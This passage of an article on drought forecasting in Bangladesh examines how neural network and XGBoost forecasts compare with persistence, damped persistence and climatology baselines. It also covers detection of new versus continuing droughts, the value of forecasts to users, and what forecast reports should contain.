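| CNN-BiLSTM | 1.115 | −0.283 | 0.355 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
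| XGBoost | 1.039 | −0.115 | 0.439 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Constant (test-period average) | 0.984 | 0 | 0.497 | 0 | 0 |

XGBoost had the highest average skill score of any model at any horizon in the study, 0.439. But four of its five runs never forecast a drought, and the fifth made only one drought forecast, which was wrong.

An NSE of −0.989 means that persistence had a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.989 times the variance of the outcomes. XGBoost's was 1.115 times the variance, and that of a constant forecast of the test-period average is the variance itself. The two skill scores are therefore

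XGBoost: 1 − 1.115/1.989 = 0.439,

constant: 1 − 1/1.989 = 0.497.

The constant's score is close to the 0.5 that forecasting the mean earns on any stationary series whose last value is uninformative.

Nobody knew the test-period average in advance, but a forecaster could have used zero, the index's long-run average. Always forecasting zero would have beaten XGBoost unless the test-period average was more than 0.33 from zero. If the values were normally distributed, the number of drought months suggests an average of roughly −0.2, which would give the zero forecast a skill of about 0.48.

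Persistence caught 22 drought months with 134 alarms, but the same number of alarms placed at random would have caught about 28. None of the four forecasts was useful for warning people at this horizon.

### Why the forecasts shrank

Like damped persistence, any forecast that minimizes squared error departs from the mean only as far as its information justifies. If its correlation with the outcome is r, the best spread for the forecasts is r times the spread of the outcomes. As information fades, the forecasts gather around the mean and rarely reach a fixed threshold. For a normally distributed index with a standard deviation of 1, forecasts reach −1 or below this often:

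| Correlation with the outcome | Share of forecasts at −1 or below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 0 | none |

The index spends 15.9 per cent of the time at −1 or below. The persistence forecast does too, at every horizon, because it repeats real values. It therefore forecasts droughts at the normal rate even at horizons too long for it to predict their timing.

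The CNN-BiLSTM followed this pattern closely. One month ahead, its forecasts of the 3-month index correlated at 0.77 with the outcomes and had 78 per cent of their spread. It detected an average of 42 of the 119 drought months one month ahead, 7 two months ahead and 0.2 three months ahead. Its skill score fell only from 0.41 to 0.39 and then 0.36 over the same horizons, because the RMSE of persistence rose by 70 per cent.

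The networks were trained on a loss that is quadratic for errors below one index unit, and XGBoost on squared error, and both losses favour forecasts shrunk toward the mean. Ahnaf and Sarkar suggest probability forecasts or training aimed at the drought threshold, which could help where the inputs contain some information about the outcome. For example, a forecast of −0.5 is well short of a drought. But if such forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the chance of a drought is 28 per cent, compared with the usual 16. A water manager might want to act on that. Changing the loss or threshold cannot help where the inputs contain no information, as seems to be the case for the 3-month index three months ahead.

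### How much of the gain was real

Damped persistence is a stricter standard. With the actual autocorrelations, its own skill against persistence, (1 − ρ(h))/2, compares with the networks' as follows:

| Months ahead | 3-month index: network, damping | 6-month index: network, damping | 12-month index: network, damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.39, 0.35 | 0.37, 0.22 | −0.03, 0.08 |
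| 3 | 0.36, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.34 | −0.13, 0.13 |

The damping figures use the mean and autocorrelation of the test period, so a real forecaster would do slightly worse.

For the 6-month index, the Bi-LSTM's skill looks steady across the three horizons. Its gain over persistence was significant at each one, and Ahnaf and Sarkar regard it as genuine. One month ahead, the network did far better than damping could have done, but by three months damping accounts for most of the skill score. The network's NSE at three months was 0.15, with a 95 per cent range from −0.13 to 0.34, so even its lead over a constant forecast is uncertain.

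The drought counts suggest that the Bi-LSTM's forecasts still contained useful information three months ahead. Of its about 80 alarms, 56 were correct, compared with 22 if the alarms had been placed at random. Persistence raised 171 alarms, of which 70 were correct, compared with 46 by chance. The equitable threat score, which accounts for chance hits, is 0.22 for the Bi-LSTM and 0.11 for persistence.

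For the 12-month index, whether a model beat the baseline depended on the training run. Over five runs, the Bi-LSTM's skill ranged from −0.01 to 0.27 one month ahead, and the CNN's ranged from −0.70 to 0.17 three months ahead. The ranges are wide partly because measuring skill against a strong baseline magnifies differences in NSE, here by a factor of 6.65 one month ahead. Small training choices also mattered. When Ahnaf and Sarkar had earlier retrained the CNN on shuffled data instead of keeping the order used for tuning, its average skill was −0.02 rather than 0.15.

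The way this index is built suggests that persistence leaves out more than a little predictable signal, contrary to their conclusion. Each month, a 12-month total gains a new month and loses the same calendar month of the previous year. The forecaster can't know the new month's value but already has the old one. Persistence misses by the difference between the two. A forecast that adds the eleven known months to a normal value for the twelfth misses only by the new month's departure from normal.

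If successive years are independent, that halves the MSE without predicting any weather, giving a skill of about 0.5 and an NSE of about 0.92. Ahnaf and Sarkar did not test this rule, and converting totals into index values could change the result a little. But the CNN's inputs included 13 months of weather, which is enough to apply the rule. The poor result for the 12-month index may therefore be due more to the models than to the limits of predictability.

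### Droughts that continue and droughts that begin

One month ahead, persistence forecasts a drought only if there is one already. It can flag a drought that continues but never one that begins. The drought months it catches are therefore exactly the continuing ones, and those it misses are the months in which a drought began:

| Index | Drought months | Continuing | Beginning | Caught by the chosen network |
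|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | 119 | 66 | 53 | 42 |
| 6-month | 156 | 120 | 36 | 111 |
| 12-month | 204 | 174 | 30 | 165 |

In every row, the network correctly forecast fewer drought months than the number that continued an existing drought. Its hits could all have been continuing droughts, so the published counts don't show whether it predicted the start of any new drought.

Ahnaf and Sarkar recommend that a warning service use a model only when it does better than persistence on both drought detection and squared error. That is the wrong test for early warning unless the service scores new droughts separately. A model that detected 40 of the 53 new droughts in the 3-month index, and nothing else, would be much more useful than persistence to a farmer deciding what to plant. It would still fail the test, because its detection rate would be 34 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for persistence.

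At longer horizons, persistence can correctly forecast a new drought by accident, if the drought under way at the forecast origin ends and another begins before the target month.

New droughts are also much harder to forecast. *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting* (2026) uses the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. At the ninth five-day step, the ECMWF's forecasts scored 0.41 for detecting dry soil. A machine-learning model, SMCast, scored only 0.05 for the onset of flash droughts, which develop within weeks, and 81 per cent of its onset alarms were false. The rarer event would score lower by chance alone, but a forecast that scores 0.05 is close to useless.

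Persistence can't predict some events because of how they are defined. *Analog forecasting of extreme-causing weather patterns using deep learning* (2019) studies the onset of very hot and very cold spells, and defines an onset as having no temperature extreme in the five days before it, so a persistence forecast can never predict one. Climatology can't either, since an extreme is far from the average. The paper doesn't compare its method with either. One possible reference is the historical frequency of onsets at that time of year, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

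### What a forecast is worth to its user

Accuracy is the size of a forecast's errors, and skill is their size relative to the errors of a reference forecast. Detection is whether the forecast flags the events that matter. A forecast's value depends on whether it improves someone's decisions, and therefore on how mistakes affect that person.

Suppose a district spends 1 unit to prepare each time a forecast indicates drought, and loses 5 units in each drought month for which it has not prepared. Preparation prevents the whole loss. With the 12-month index one month ahead, the totals over the 576 cases would be:

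| Policy | Loss of 5 units if unprepared | Loss of 2 units if unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Follow persistence | 357 | 267 |
| Follow the CNN | 380 | 264 |
| Always prepare | 576 | 576 |
| Never prepare | 1,020 | 408 |

The CNN had a positive skill score of 0.148, but the first district would do better with persistence, which misses fewer droughts. The second would do very slightly better with the CNN, which raises fewer false alarms. The two forecasts do equally well at a loss of about 2.4 units. The first district might do better still by acting on a milder forecast than −1, but the published counts aren't enough to check this.

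The value also depends on whether the index measures the droughts that people experience. Ahnaf and Sarkar calculated theirs from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They also calculated the index from rain gauges, and ERA5 identified only 65 per cent of the drought months in the gauge record on the 3-month index and 52 per cent on the 12-month index. Even a perfect forecast of the ERA5 index would miss the rest. For 2019 to 2022, the Bi-LSTM's skill on the 6-month index fell from 0.37 to 0.12 when they scored its forecasts against the gauges instead of ERA5.

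### What a report should contain

A short report on the Bi-LSTM could look like this. The target is the 6-month index in 576 cases from 2019 to 2024, including 156 drought months. The reference forecast repeats the latest value of the same index at every horizon. The network's scores are averages over five training runs, and the 95 per cent ranges come from a block bootstrap that keeps each month's eight divisions together.

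| | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, Bi-LSTM | 0.491 | 0.687 | 0.851 |
| RMSE, persistence | 0.609 | 0.865 | 1.069 |
| RMSE, constant (test-period average) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Skill against persistence | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 95% range | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Lowest and highest run | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.32, 0.48 | 0.32, 0.42 |
| Drought months caught, Bi-LSTM | 111 | 79 | 56 |
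| False alarms, Bi-LSTM | 25 | 31 | 24 |
| Drought months caught, persistence | 120 | 91 | 70 |
| False alarms, persistence | 42 | 76 | 101 |
| New droughts caught, Bi-LSTM | not published | not published | not published |

The raw errors come first because readers can calculate any skill score from them, but can't recover the errors from a skill score. The first three rows show that the network's skill score stayed the same while its error grew rapidly, and that persistence had become worse than a constant forecast by the third month.

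Ahnaf and Sarkar advise treating a positive skill score alongside a negative NSE as a sign that the reference has failed. This is a good warning, but the NSE uses an average known only afterwards, so a slightly negative value doesn't prove that a model would have lost to a real climatology forecast. A report on new forecasts should therefore replace that average with a climatology forecast that someone could have issued at the time.

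*Prediction of Drought and Flash Drought in Africa at the Seasonal-to-Subseasonal Scale* (2026) comes close to following this advice. It uses climatology as its main reference because climatology was harder to beat than persistence in its tests. It also plots the errors of the model, persistence and climatology at every horizon.

The exact reference matters because "the naive forecast" can mean repeating the last value or repeating the last season, so a reported gain over it is ambiguous. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, produces both forecasts with a software function called SeasonalNaive, which repeats the last value when the cycle is one step and the last season when the cycle is longer. The benchmark sets the cycle to one step for five of its nine data sources, so the two forecasts are identical on those five. Averaged over all nine, the scaled error of the last-value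 forecast was 22 per cent higher than that of the seasonal forecast, so on the other four sources it must have been roughly 50 per cent higher.

An interval shows whether the gain could be luck, and the spread between runs shows whether someone else training the model should expect the same result. The report also has to state whether it averaged the runs' skill scores or their forecasts. For the 12-month index three months ahead, the CNN's five skill scores average −0.13. The average of its five forecasts had a skill of about +0.06, calculated from the published error differences, because the runs' errors partly cancelled. The choice changes the sign of the result, although the gain was nowhere near significant.

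The report should also include how the model was chosen. Ahnaf and Sarkar decided before making the five runs that a new network had to beat the earlier choice by more than the spread between runs. This prevented them from choosing a network because of a lucky run. However, they applied the rule to skill in the test period, so the chosen networks may still look a little better than they are.

Event scores need their own reference forecast. For the 3-month index three months ahead, raising an alarm every month would give a critical success index of 0.21, more than twice persistence's 0.095. For the 6-month index, it would give 0.27, the same as persistence. It is safest to report the hits, misses and false alarms of both the forecast and its reference, so that readers can allow for chance or decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. The last row of the table, which matters most for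 early warning, is empty because the study did not separate new droughts from continuing ones.

Finally, the report should give the skill at each horizon rather than an average, which can hide a change from beating persistence to losing to it, or the reverse. The CNN's skill on the 12-month index was 0.148, −0.025 and −0.129 at one, two and three months, which averages almost zero. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the network and persistence were equally good throughout, when the network was ahead at one month and behind by the third.

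### Guidelines and actual practice

Published guidelines recommend comparing forecasts with a simple benchmark but differ on which one to use. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a checklist developed with a panel of 46 epidemic modellers and users of forecasts. Under the checklist, researchers should compare their results with a benchmark where possible and justify their choice of benchmark. They should also explain the length of the forecast horizon, present the uncertainty, and show how accuracy changes as the horizon grows.

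Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the seasonal naive forecast as the simplest benchmark for clearly seasonal data. For series close to a random walk, such as share prices, Sitaula and Opitz recommend comparing each model with persistence before comparing models with one another. They also recommend reporting the mean and spread over training runs instead of the best run.

Persistence is a good minimum standard for share prices, but in Bangladesh XGBoost beat it easily three months ahead without any sign of useful information. EPIFORGE gives an autoregression and a seasonal average as examples of benchmarks. Both return to the mean when the last value is uninformative, so either would probably have shown that XGBoost's advantage over persistence was not evidence of skill.

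The medical guidance in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* asks whether researchers compared an algorithm with the best technology now in use, as well as with uninformed guessing. It warns of "weak comparator" bias, in which a new method looks good because its competitors are poor. A forecaster could compare a model with guessing and still leave out persistence, which is often much harder to beat than guessing.

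Surveys suggest that many researchers do not compare their forecasts with persistence. Ahnaf and Sarkar cite a 2026 review by Luz and colleagues, in which 20 to 25 per cent of deep-learning drought studies reported no explicit baseline. The share that reported no comparison with persistence is at least that high, because a study that compares one neural network with another has a baseline but may not include persistence.

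*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examines algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for example from phone data. About 77 per cent of the studies did not compare the algorithm with each patient's own baseline. Always predicting each patient's usual mood can explain more than 80 per cent of the variance in some measures, so an algorithm can score well just by learning which patients tend to be cheerful. Pooling places with different climates causes the same problem. The 77 per cent is not comparable with the drought figure, because it includes studies with an unsuitable comparison as well as those with none.

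A user's last answer to a health questionnaire can also be a strong forecast. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* tested simple rules on seven sets of questionnaires from health apps. Repeating the user's last answer was the best simple rule in four sets, and using the user's average was best in the other three. These rules sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

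The cost of leaving out persistence is visible in earlier work on Bangladesh. Ahnaf and Sarkar compared the R² of one-month persistence in their test, here the squared correlation, with the best values that Al Mamun and colleagues had published in 2024 for machine-learning models:

| Index | Persistence | Best published value |
|---|---|---|
| 3-month | 0.432 | 0.602 |
| 6-month | 0.611 | 0.512 |
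| 12-month | 0.855 | 0.871 |

The data and test periods differ, and the earlier models estimated the index using a random split of the record, which is usually easier than forecasting it. Even so, repeating last month's value did better than those models on the 6-month index and almost as well on the 12-month index.
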